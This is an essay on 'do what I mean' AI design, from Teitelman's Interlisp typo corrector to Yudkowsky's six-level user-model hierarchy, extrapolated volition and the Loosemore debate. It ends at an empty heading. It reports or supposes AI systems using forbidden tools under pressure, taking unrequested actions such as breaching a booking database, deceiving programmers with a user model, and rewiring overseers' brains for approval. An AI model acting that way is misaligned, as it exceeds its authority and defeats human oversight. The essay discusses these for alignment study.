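# Do-What-I-Mean AI systems: levels of understanding a user, and the problems of asking the user

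## What "do what I mean" means and where the idea came from

"Do what I mean" (DWIM) is a design aim for computer systems: the system should act on what its user intended when that differs from the literal instruction, using some model of what the user wants or believes. The phrase began around 1970 as the name of a program that corrected programmers' typing mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, later applied it to the harder problem of how a capable system should carry out a request that nobody could have written out in full.

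An exchange in a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores shows the difference between a sentence's literal and intended meanings. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the answer is yes. They look, find none, and ask where it is. The reply is "In the cells of the eggplant." Both answers are true but useless, because the person wanted something to drink and saw no need to say so.

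### Why instructions are always incomplete

A more careful question would not have helped much. "Is there any drinkable water?" would still cover melted ice in a tray and a bottle that belongs to a flatmate. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), use the eggplant exchange to argue that wants are always underspecified, since nobody can list every caveat and exception. In their own example, you ask a friend for coffee, and the friend pours a cup or buys one. You don't have to rule out a bag of raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger's hand, because neither occurs to your friend. A competent listener knows enough of the context to guess right, or knows to ask. Guesses still fail sometimes, and more often when two people differ more in age, culture and background.

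The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how listeners fill the gap. His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation assume each other to be contributing what its purpose requires, which means giving enough information, saying what they believe to be true, staying relevant and being reasonably clear. This assumption lets listeners infer things the speaker hasn't stated. Suppose the answer to the refrigerator question had been "There's some orange juice." A cooperative speaker who knew of any water would have mentioned it, so the listener concludes that there is none, and probably also that the juice is on offer. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. The eggplant joke also depends on one, because a plain "yes" implicates that there is drinkable water, and the speaker knew there wasn't any.

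A machine that takes requests in ordinary language faces all of this, and the harm from a wrong guess depends on what the machine can do. For most of the 2010s, a voice assistant that misheard was a nuisance. Schneier and Raghavan point out that language models now run inside software that gives them a browser, a command line or a payment system and lets them act without checking with the user. The programmer Simon Willison asked one such system, Anthropic's Fable, to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. It found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. That was harmless, but if a system that behaves this way were asked to book a sold-out flight, it might break into the airline's booking database to get the seat.

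### Teitelman's DWIM

Warren Teitelman wrote the original DWIM for BBN Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp that the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman supplied to AI laboratories. BBN Lisp was renamed Interlisp in 1972, according to the *Interlisp Timeline*. Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* (2008) dates DWIM to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968.

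He built DWIM out of irritation. In 1960 a Fortran compiler had reported that the word DIMENSION on line 70 was misspelled, and he wondered why, if it could detect that, it did not accept the word and carry on. Years later he was working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. So DWIM needed very little understanding of its user, because it could recognize typing errors without any knowledge of the program's purpose.

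*Automatic Error Correction*, the chapter on DWIM in an early Interlisp manual, describes how DWIM handled unknown words. Normally, the Lisp interpreter stopped with an error when it met a name that had no definition. With DWIM switched on, Teitelman's program first compared the name with a list of likely words, such as the functions this user called most often. Closeness fell with the number of letters that disagreed and rose with the length of the longer word, so PRTTYPRNT counted as closer to PRETTYPRINT than CS to CONS, although each pair differs by two letters. A doubled letter or a single swapped pair did not count as a disagreement. DWIM proposed the closest word if it was close enough, but proposed nothing if two words tied. For example, CONZ is equally close to the Lisp functions CONS and COND, so it still produced an error.

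Whether DWIM asked before acting depended partly on a setting. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections to a user's program without asking and printed a line reporting each one. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it displayed the correction with a question mark and waited. Some corrections needed approval in either mode, including those for an 8 or 9 typed in place of a parenthesis, a mistake that changes the structure of the whole expression. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM assumed an answer, by default "yes". A user who wanted more time could press the space bar to stop the timer.

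The manual's worked example is a factorial function that contains five mistakes. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM repairs all five while the function runs, asks about two of them, and prints 6, the correct factorial of 3. In the CAUTIOUS version, the user answers three questions and DWIM answers the other two itself. Teitelman recalled that people would start a computation, go for coffee, and return to find that it had finished and DWIM had made several corrections.

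Teitelman and Masinter's *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981) turned the DWIM package into a general philosophy of interface design. Every part of a system should interpret unrecognized input reasonably, as an agent would when reading a request in context, and should not stop users to ask for an obvious correction or detail.

What is obvious depends on whose habits one has in mind. Teitelman built DWIM around his own typing, and according to FOLDOC's *DWIM*, an online dictionary entry taken from a glossary of programmers' slang, it often miscorrected the typos of people who typed differently. Users of MacLisp, a rival dialect, joked that the letters stood for "Do What Teitelman Means", and others said "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". By contrast, according to the early manual, perhaps fifty users' experience showed that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error". The manual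 gives no counts to support this, so the disagreement is between the builders' impression and the critics' jokes.

The same chapter claims that a wrong correction does no harm. It reasons that the computation had already failed and the user would have had to step in anyway; now he interrupts, undoes the change and makes the right one. A footnote notes one exception, a correction that sets off something destructive before the user can stop it, but says that this had not yet happened. The FOLDOC entry describes such a case. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at the Xerox PARC research center, where he then worked. The editor there marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name, and a colleague typed "delete *$" to clear them out. Finding none, DWIM assumed that he meant "delete *" and began to delete every file on the disk. Half a dozen or so were gone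 before the colleague stopped it. The story is folklore, with no date and no named victim, and it concerns file commands rather than Lisp itself. A later edition of the chapter, in the Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM*, still reports no such incident. Even so, the story shows that the "no harm" argument holds only when the user can see an error in time and undo it.

By about 1991 Masinter himself had given up on the idea. In a newsgroup post, *Graphical user interfaces*, he wrote that DWIM "has fallen into disrepute" and that no programming system of the day would dare to guess what a programmer meant, although it had originally seemed like a good idea.

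### The task AI

Teitelman's DWIM ran only when an instruction had failed, whereas alignment theorists use the phrase for instructions that work as stated but produce something the user never wanted. The main source is a group of articles from the mid-2010s on Arbital, a website where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* defines DWIM as the ability of an aligned artificial general intelligence to produce better plans using an explicit model of what the user wants or believes, and ranks that ability in levels.

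The system Yudkowsky had in mind is a task AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AI that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that it can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. A task AI ordered to paint a car pink should paint the car and then stop, rather than treat any additional pink paint in the universe as an improvement.

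Arbital gives several reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. The user is available before and during the task, so the system can ask about unclear orders, though Arbital notes that it has to notice the ambiguity first. A task AI needs only as much power as its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A task AI's work also comes to an end, and its designers have less to describe. Explaining "cure cancer" in a way that excludes killing the patient is hard, but may still be simpler than giving a complete account of everything that matters. Even so, Arbital estimates that moving from a sovereign to a task AI might lower the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

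A task AI also has a drawback, which is that whoever gives the orders can use its power. The temptation to misuse that power lasts as long as the system is in use, whereas with a sovereign AI it arises mainly during development.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the page that he doubted the distinction adds much safety. He imagined modifying a safe task AI so that it only occasionally consults the human when the original would have, and otherwise predicts the reply and acts as if it had received it. He argued that the modified system can fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or if the original would have failed too. The original also has a serious handicap, because it needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision. Those people will want advice from other AI systems, which need people in turn, so the human effort could grow exponentially.

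Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough is the hard part. He thought it plausibly much easier to get a burrito from a cautious system, which avoids needless side effects and reports large ones for the user to check, than to build a system that correctly predicts what humans would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build. He also worried about a case where the system correctly predicts that the user would approve a plan, but the approval is a mistake and the plan kills the user. However, a task AI that showed the user the same plan would get the same approval, so this worry applies to any reliance on approval, not only to predicted approval. He and Christiano still differ on how often, and how badly, a system mispredicts its user, which is an empirical question. Christiano expected most such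 errors to be harmless. Decades earlier, DWIM had handled the question by treating a few seconds of silence as a yes.

### User model, query and check

A *user model* is the system's internal account of what the user values, believes, expects or would say. In Teitelman's program, it consisted of a list of frequently used words and some assumptions about typing errors. A *query* is any question the system asks the user before or during a task, including a request to approve a plan. A *check* is the step at which the user inspects a proposed interpretation or plan and accepts, changes or refuses it. DWIM made a query when it printed "ITIMS -> ITIMES ?", and the user performed a check by reading the line and typing Y or N, but no check took place if the user was away.

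These terms help separate failures that look alike from the outside. A system may lack the information to work out what the user meant. In the "delete *$" story, DWIM had no record that the dollar sign marked backup files, and a better user model would have prevented the loss of the files on the disk.

A system may also know what the user meant and not act on it. Whoever gave the eggplant answer presumably understood the question, so more information about thirst would not have improved the reply. Schneier and Raghavan mention research in which AI systems under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. The rules were explicit, so a gap in the instructions was very unlikely to be the problem.

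A system that asks the user what they mean can also ask badly. It may ask about the wrong thing, word the question so that one answer is easier to give than the other, or ask so often that the user stops reading. Schneier and Raghavan want a benchmark for how far AI systems stray from what people mean by their requests. They warn against using that score alone, because a system could get a perfect score by constantly asking clarifying questions and never doing the job.

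## Six levels of understanding a user

Yudkowsky's hierarchy on Arbital has six levels, which differ in what the system's model of the user contains. A system at the lowest level knows nothing about human intentions, while one at the highest acts on what its user would want after far more learning and reflection than any person could manage. In the levels' names, "I" is the user and "you" is the system. Yudkowsky uses the request "cure cancer" to illustrate three of the levels, and it also fits the other three.

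### No understanding of intentions

At the lowest level, the system has a task but no model of the user. If it is told to cure a patient's cancer, it looks for plans that eliminate the cancer. Some of those plans also kill the patient, and the system has no reason to rank them lower, because nobody has told it that the user would mind.

The user therefore has to vet every possible effect of every plan. Adding the rule "the patient must survive" excludes plans that kill the patient, but still allows plans that leave the patient in a coma. The user adds a new rule each time they refuse a plan, and the rules cover only the effects they thought to look for.

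### Do What You Don't Know I Dislike

The name seems to mean that the system may do anything it does not know the user dislikes. Its user model holds background facts about some human goals and about which parts of the world people consider significant. For the cancer request, it helps to know that effects on health matter and that users generally prefer plans that leave people healthy. A surgical plan from this system includes sealing the blood vessels that the surgeon cuts, even though nobody asked for that. The user still vets the plan, but reaches an acceptable one after fewer rounds of questions and vetoes.

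These facts are about people in general, so the user has to look for whatever is unusual in the particular case. One patient might refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, and another might rather keep her voice than gain a year of life. The system can't tell that a plan that suits most patients would be bad for either of them.

### Do What You Know I Understood

The next level adds a model of what people believe. For any plan, the system now compares its own forecast with the one it attributes to the user and reports where they differ.

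Suppose an engineer orders a configuration change on a server. She expects about a 1% chance that it will cause an outage, and the system's estimate is 30%. The system can report that gap without knowing whether she minds outages, because it only has to compare two probabilities of the same event.

Whether the gap should change her decision depends on her values, which the system doesn't know. Suppose the change is worth 5 units to her and an outage would lose her 100. By her own estimate the expected loss is 1, so she should go ahead. By the system's estimate it is 30, so she shouldn't. If an outage would lose her only 10, the expected losses are 0.1 and 3, and the change is worth making on either estimate. The system can't tell these cases apart, so it reports the gap in both, and she has to work out whether it matters. She also has to check which forecast is right. Perhaps she has already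 moved the traffic to another machine, and the system's 30% is based on old information.

In the cancer case, a doctor might approve a course of chemotherapy expecting a full recovery, while the system predicts that the treatment will leave the patient infertile. A system with only a list of significant things would raise this if fertility were on the list, while one that compares its forecast with the doctor's would raise it because the doctor doesn't expect it. The drawback of comparing forecasts is that the system would raise too many issues, because every plan has countless consequences about which the user has vague or mistaken expectations, and most of them don't matter.

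### Do What I Know I Mean

Yudkowsky shortens this level's name to DWIKIM. The user model is now an explicit psychological model of preference, which predicts people's behavior in a way that helps show what they want. Yudkowsky's example is a system that reads a large amount of online writing, builds a model of human psychology from it, and guesses that the user wants the cancer cured out of altruism, so that the patient will be healthier.

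Guessing the user's purpose helps in situations that no list covers. If the aim is the patient's health, it is a poor plan to remove the tumor but leave the patient bedridden for life, even though this does what the user asked. If the tumor turns out to be benign, the system can point out that an operation might do more harm than good.

The system's guess about the user's purpose may also be wrong. A researcher running a drug trial might say "cure this cancer" and mean "with this drug", because she needs to learn whether the drug works. A surgical cure would help the patient but ruin the trial. This mistake is fairly easy to catch because the user *knows* her purpose, so the system can state its guess and she can say whether it is right.

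### Do What I Don't Know I Mean

At the fifth level (DWIDKIM), the system takes some basic steps beyond the user's current opinions and can notice when further knowledge might change the user's mind. For example, a user orders aggressive treatment for an elderly man's tumor. The medical records suggest that the tumor is growing so slowly that the patient will probably die of something else first, and the treatment has serious side effects. The system's model predicts that the user would cancel the order if the user knew this.

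It could cancel the treatment itself or tell the user what it found. Arbital recommends telling the user unless people trust the model a great deal. An older example helps explain why. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. A helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. The first two options leave the choice with Fred, while the last two act on a prediction about him. Any of the four would get Fred his diamond, because the story stipulates what he wants and where the diamond is.

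Outside the story, the system has to be right about the fact, about the user not knowing it, and about what he would do if he learned it. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, all three hold only about 73% of the time. The researcher could confirm a guess about her drug trial in advance, but this user can't confirm the prediction without first hearing the fact, and telling him the fact already warns him.

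Yudkowsky also had a moral reason. He thought that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky didn't offer this as a complete rule for machines, since genies are not human and need different precautions.

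Travel booking is a fair test of the recommendation. A user asks a system that can read her email to book a Monday evening flight to Madrid for a meeting on Tuesday. A message she hasn't opened moves the meeting to Thursday. The system could predict her reaction and book a Wednesday flight, which would usually be the flight she wanted. But she may have heard about the change by phone and still want to fly on Monday to see a client. She may be unable to make Thursday and prefer not to go at all, or the message may only be a proposal. A warning would take her a few seconds to read and could save her the fare for a wrong ticket.

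Even when the prediction is correct, silent rebooking also leaves her false belief uncorrected. She still thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, and she may arrange the rest of her week around that.

A system that only compared beliefs could have reported the same discrepancy. The preference model also lets the system choose which discrepancies to report. The traveler is probably also wrong about which type of aircraft she will fly on, but a system that models her preferences won't mention it because she doesn't care. In the server case, the system would warn the engineer when an outage costs 100 and could stay quiet when it costs 10.

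Acting without a warning seems fine in one of Yudkowsky's own examples, from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. A friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring that. The friend sees at once what you brought and can easily refuse it, whereas a traveler may not look closely at her ticket until it is too late to change it. Warning first therefore matters most when a mistake is serious or hard to notice.

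### Extrapolated volition

At the top level, extrapolated volition, the system does what the user, or everyone, would have told it to do if they were as intelligent as the system, knew more, could weigh arguments better and understood themselves better. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose B if he knew the diamond was in it.

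Knowledge is the easiest thing to extrapolate. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky also imagines people who think faster, are more the people they wish they were, and have grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he had become that person, he would be horrified by the decision, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Arbital's later list for a single person has only increased knowledge, increased consideration of arguments, and increased reflectivity, which covers self-knowledge and to some degree self-control.

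Yudkowsky described how an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when nobody can say whether you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. You would readily accept a short-distance extrapolation once you heard it. A medium-distance one would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to you.

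The slow-growing tumor was a short-distance case. At a longer distance, the system might conclude that a fully informed user would put the effort into preventing a disease that kills more people, or would hold views about aging and death that today's user can't understand. The system would then treat "cure cancer" as one piece of evidence about what the user cares about, rather than as an order to carry out.

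Checking such a result is hard because the user asked for it on account of their own limited judgment. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He compared the judge to an American from 1800 who is shown the year 2000. He thought even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto by people of the present could therefore block a real improvement, but if nobody looked at the outcome, a plain malfunction would go unnoticed.

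Under the essay's proposal, a young system should leave a problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess when spread and muddle grow too high. Yudkowsky also wanted distant extrapolations to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our incomprehensible future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake. He thought this a weak reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Within days he had made these rules about influence optional, so the first version of the system might leave them out.

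The main objection to extrapolated volition is that there are many ways to idealize a person, and they may give different answers. The answer could depend on whether Fred learns the facts or hears the moral arguments first, who teaches him, and how much his character may change along the way. A comment under Arbital's article discusses a case attributed to Sobel, a critic of theories that define a person's good by the advice of an ideal self. The ideal self might recommend death because it sees the original life as hopelessly inferior to its own. The commenter proposes limiting the ideal self to knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time and resources. It would then regard the original as misinformed but able to improve. That may be a sensible fix, but it also illustrates the objection, because the ideal self recommends death under one idealization and gives advice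 on how to live under another.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, groups the difficulties under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Circularity arises if you let your idealized self choose the right idealization, because you need an idealization to find out what that self would choose. Indeterminacy is the worry that idealization could give many answers. Passivity is the mistake of treating your values as something to discover in a hypothetical person, when you partly have to decide what to value. Carlsmith concludes that, without some strong empirical assumptions, idealization can't supply the authoritative standard of value that some people hope for.

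Yudkowsky anticipated the problem and conceded that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different stable endpoints. He was content with any endpoint that made a good place to live. His main reply is that the system should act only where the answers agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes would rule out being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, while their wishes about pizza toppings would vary. The system should prevent those deaths and not interfere with people's pizzas. The Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky as adding that, where an extrapolation could settle in several places, the system should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them. He concludes that if the extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the designers probably picked a silly way to extrapolate and should rethink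 it.

This works well for poisoned juice, which almost any idealization of almost anyone would reject. It is less convincing where reasonable idealizations disagree about something important, since keeping every option open is itself a decision when the options exclude each other. Designers who call a method "silly" because of its results are also relying on their present judgment, which the method was supposed to improve on. Critics of idealized-desire theories in philosophy similarly complain that people tune the idealization until it yields answers they already believed. Yudkowsky sees part of this danger and warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

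An AI that acts on many people's wishes also needs a method for combining them. In one proposal, which Arbital takes from Bostrom, extrapolated versions of people bargain as in a parliament, and if they fail to agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this fallback. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without an agreement, everyone else faces an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore give up nearly everything to the 1% in return for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random-dictator fallback. He had already advised against using extrapolated volition for a first advanced system, and preferred a task AI for that role.

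### Whether the levels form a ladder

Only some of the levels depend on the one below. In the server example, the system needs a model of the user's beliefs but not of their values, so it could compare forecasts without the background knowledge that would lead it to seal blood vessels. Inferring preferences, however, does require knowing beliefs. Someone who watches Fred reach for box A, and doesn't know that he thinks the diamond is inside, will conclude that he likes box A. To predict a change of mind, the system needs to model both beliefs and preferences, because it has to know what information the user is missing and how the user would respond to it. Arbital suggests that designers might have to build a DWIKIM system first and then instruct it to carry out extrapolated volition, because terms like "know more" are too complicated to specify directly.

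Language models make the question practical. They learn about people in general from a huge amount of human writing, which is how Yudkowsky imagined a system acquiring DWIKIM, and they can easily suggest why someone would want a cancer cured. Keeping track of what one particular user believes is a different skill, and the evidence that models have it is mixed.

The simplest test uses beliefs that the user states. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, gave models statements of the form "I believe that p" and then asked "Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes even when p is false. For the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, the team put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onward were on average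 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

The same models did much better on other people's beliefs. With sentences such as "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for the older ones. So the newer models can evidently represent a false belief, but they have trouble when the belief is the user's own. I suspect a habit of correcting people interferes with reporting what the user believes, though the figures don't establish the cause. A system that compares beliefs should correct the user, but it should also report accurately what the user thinks, or the user can't tell which expectation is the problem. These tests can't settle how well current systems do, because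 they ask an odd question that few users would ask and they predate the leading models of 2026.

Beliefs that the system must infer are a harder test. Psychologists test whether children can infer beliefs by telling them stories in which someone leaves a room and another person moves an object. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, every language model answered questions about such stories correctly. But small changes to a story can lead models to answer wrongly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives the example of a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who can't see inside will believe the bag holds chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, they will see the popcorn. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust to changes of this kind.

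According to the same review, many of these errors come from gaps in what models know about the physical world, since a model trained only on text has no experience of seeing what is inside a transparent bag. If so, better knowledge of psychology wouldn't fix them. To predict an engineer's expectations, a system has to know what her monitoring screen displays as well as how engineers think.

Models can also attribute beliefs to people without evidence. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses dialogue in which one speaker directs the other's search, and compares a model's record of what each speaker believes and intends with a reference record. Some of the model's entries are "unsupported", meaning that they sound plausible but have no basis in the dialogue or the surroundings. For example, a model might record that the searcher has adopted the goal of following the director's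 instructions when the reference record shows no new goal. In a system that reports gaps, an invented belief would produce a false alarm, or hide a real gap by crediting the user with an expectation she doesn't have.

Two test designs from 2026 come closer to what a task AI would face. In *BASIS* (2026), a simulated user gives an explicit instruction while holding a false belief about what is wrong. When a fix fails, the user keeps the belief and tries harder in the same direction, like someone who keeps restarting a router when the real problem is an unpaid bill. To help, the system has to infer the belief from the pattern of actions. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) introduces changes of belief at known points in a conversation and then asks questions such as what a speaker believed before the fifth turn. This matters for approvals because a user may approve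 a plan early on and later learn something that undermines it, leaving the approval based on a belief she no longer holds.

A system can therefore be good at guessing motives but unreliable at guessing beliefs, which is risky. It might see the traveler ask for a Monday flight, miss that she has the wrong date, and conclude that she likes to arrive early. It could then confidently plan her next trip around a preference she doesn't have.

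### What a detailed user model costs

Some of the risks Yudkowsky lists concern the system's users. These include complacency, moral hazard and queries that could harm or sway users. The other risks come from the user model.

If the system generates plans from its model of what the user wants, and people don't fully supervise some of those plans, then that model is in effect the system's goal. A richer model therefore means a more complicated goal, which Arbital argues would be harder to train and more likely to break. One remedy is to have a simpler process generate the plans and use the user model only to flag those that look problematic. An error in the model then causes a missed or needless warning, which is usually less serious than a bad plan generated from the model.

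Yudkowsky claims that an accurate model of people also makes it easier for a system to deceive its programmers if something else has gone wrong. In the server example, a well-behaved system decides what to report by consulting its record of what the engineer doesn't expect. A system with a bad goal could use the same record to identify effects she is unlikely to look for.

Modeling a user in detail also carries a risk that Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. To predict how a patient would respond to a painful treatment, a very capable system might simulate the patient in such detail that the simulation is a mind and feels the pain. Switching off the simulation afterward might amount to killing someone. Nobody knows how much detail this would take, or whether any simulation could suffer. A simple model, such as a note that an engineer expects a 1% chance of an outage, is surely safe. Extrapolated volition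 is more worrying because it may require the system to model a person through years of learning and moral change.

### The behaviorist genie

The opposite approach is to keep the system from modeling minds in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may use only an approved class of simple models for minds, but can understand material objects and technology as well as its designers can make it. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when researchers disapproved of talk about people's inner mental lives.

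The design addresses several dangers at once. A system without detailed models of people can't simulate a suffering patient, and would find it hard to manipulate its programmers. The restriction could also cover distant superintelligences and the system's own mind, which would make self-improvement somewhat harder. Yudkowsky thought such a system could still achieve very important things through its knowledge of materials and technology. He considered it one of the few proposed restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it useless.

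Enforcing the restriction is difficult. In one version of the design, the system, which could possibly modify itself, detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to an approved model. It would need a reliable test for which computations are *not* persons that covers every hypothesis the system might consider, resists loopholes, and still allows enough computation to get work done. Recognizing when a model is of a person is also hard, since people affect so much of what a system might study. The other version uses known algorithms that don't improve themselves, and people approve each new subject the system may model. They would be overwhelmed if the system asked to model a new subject every second.

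Even if the restriction held, it would limit how well the system could understand requests. A behaviorist genie could know that bleeding is bad for patients and seal the blood vessels. If the engineer typed in her estimate of 1%, it could compare that with its own 30%, since using a single number hardly requires modeling her mind. But it couldn't guess why she wants the change or what would make her call it off. Users would have to explain many purposes and exceptions that a system with a better model of them could have supplied, and check more of each plan themselves.

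One commenter doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of efficacy for safety unless coordination were very good and every other reasonable approach had failed. The commenter also doubts that the restriction would help much. If designers had nearly solved the problem of controlling an AI, and it became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, that would suggest a deep fault likely to cause harm some other way. This is a good argument about manipulation, but it doesn't address mindcrime, because a perfectly loyal system could still simulate someone in pain while trying to predict what its user wants. The doubt about efficacy looks stronger now than when the comment was written, since today's leading systems are built on language models, which learn about human minds from their training text.

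## Understanding an instruction and acting on it

The six levels describe what a system knows about its user. A system could reach a high level and still do something its user would hate, because knowing what someone wants is different from trying to bring it about. Some critics of the case for AI risk have doubted that this difference could lead to disaster, arguing that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to carry out an order in a ruinous way.

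### The burning building

The best-known thought experiment is from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that can reset time after an outcome you don't want. You set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99% of the time.

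Because the pump doesn't take instructions in English, you show it a photo of your mother and make a reset less likely the farther she is from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which makes a reset much less likely because it moves her far from the center. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

You wanted her alive, and you would also prefer her unburned and not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog if it saved her, though you'd rather avoid it. Each preference you leave out allows another bad rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

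The pump also has a Regret Button, and its default settings make it extremely unlikely that anyone will press it. As you start to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you. The setting was meant to prevent regret, but it only prevented button presses, which your death also does.

A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. The pump has no user model, which puts it at the lowest of the six levels, so its failure is unsurprising. It is less obvious that a system with an excellent user model would fail too.

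### Loosemore's argument and the reply

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that it wouldn't. His targets were stories in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or learns to recognize happiness from pictures of smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Bill Hibbard had already objected that the second story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore's argument is more general, and goes roughly as follows:

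1. A system that nobody could stop would need an excellent understanding of the world, including what people mean by their words.
2. It would therefore know, or could learn by asking, that "make people happy" didn't mean a dopamine drip.
3. It would also know that its own reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to stop searching before it has considered everything.
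4. If its programmers protested that a plan conflicted with their intentions, a system that knew all this would treat the protest as evidence of a mistake and drop the plan.
5. So a system that went ahead anyway would have to be too stupid to be dangerous, or else contain a contradiction.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind the stories the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks it comes from picturing an AI as a logic engine with an explicit goal statement. Human minds, he says, balance many weak constraints at once, so a single badly worded goal can't control what they do. He points out that about seven billion working minds of this kind existed when he wrote, while no general intelligence had been built as a logic engine. He expects that even a superintelligent logic engine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself more safely.

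The usual reply accepts the first three premises and rejects the fourth. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in 2013 against an earlier statement of Loosemore's view, and people remember it by the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online response to Loosemore, applies the same reply to the drip. The AI would understand that nobody wanted the drip and that its programmers now considered its goal a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

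A system's knowledge that it is fallible doesn't help as much as Loosemore thinks. Suppose the programmers chose a brain-scanner reading as their measure of happiness, and the system's goal is to raise that reading. A system that knows it makes mistakes has a good reason to check its data and recalculate whether a drip would raise the reading. The programmers' protest is evidence that they picked the wrong measure. The system can fully accept this, but it has no bearing on what raises the reading. The protest would matter if the goal were "whatever our programmers meant by happiness", because then it would be evidence about the goal itself. So Loosemore's fourth premise holds for a system that already aims at what people meant, and the dispute is about how to build one.

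An obvious suggestion is to give the system exactly that goal. Bensinger answered that programmers have to put the goal into an early version of the system, which may not yet understand what "what I mean" refers to, so they would have to supply a rough definition. Even once the system was clever enough to see the flaws in that definition, it would still be pursuing it. And if the programmers did find a reliable way to make an AI care about what they meant, they would have solved the hard problem rather than avoided it.

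Loosemore has a stronger argument about checking. Yudkowsky had agreed that it would be good for an AI to compare its goals with what its programmers say they intended, but he warned that a system told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since a system that has to ask before it acts should ask before altering anyone's brain.

They seem to have different designs in mind. If the system tries to increase the amount of approval it gets, it can do so by rewiring the programmers, and the Regret Button fails for the same reason. If the system instead needs approval for every plan before it acts, it would need approval before rewiring the programmers. Loosemore's objection works against the claim that the first design is the only one available. The second design still has to require approval for everything the system does, including how it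 presents a plan to the people who approve it.

### What language models changed

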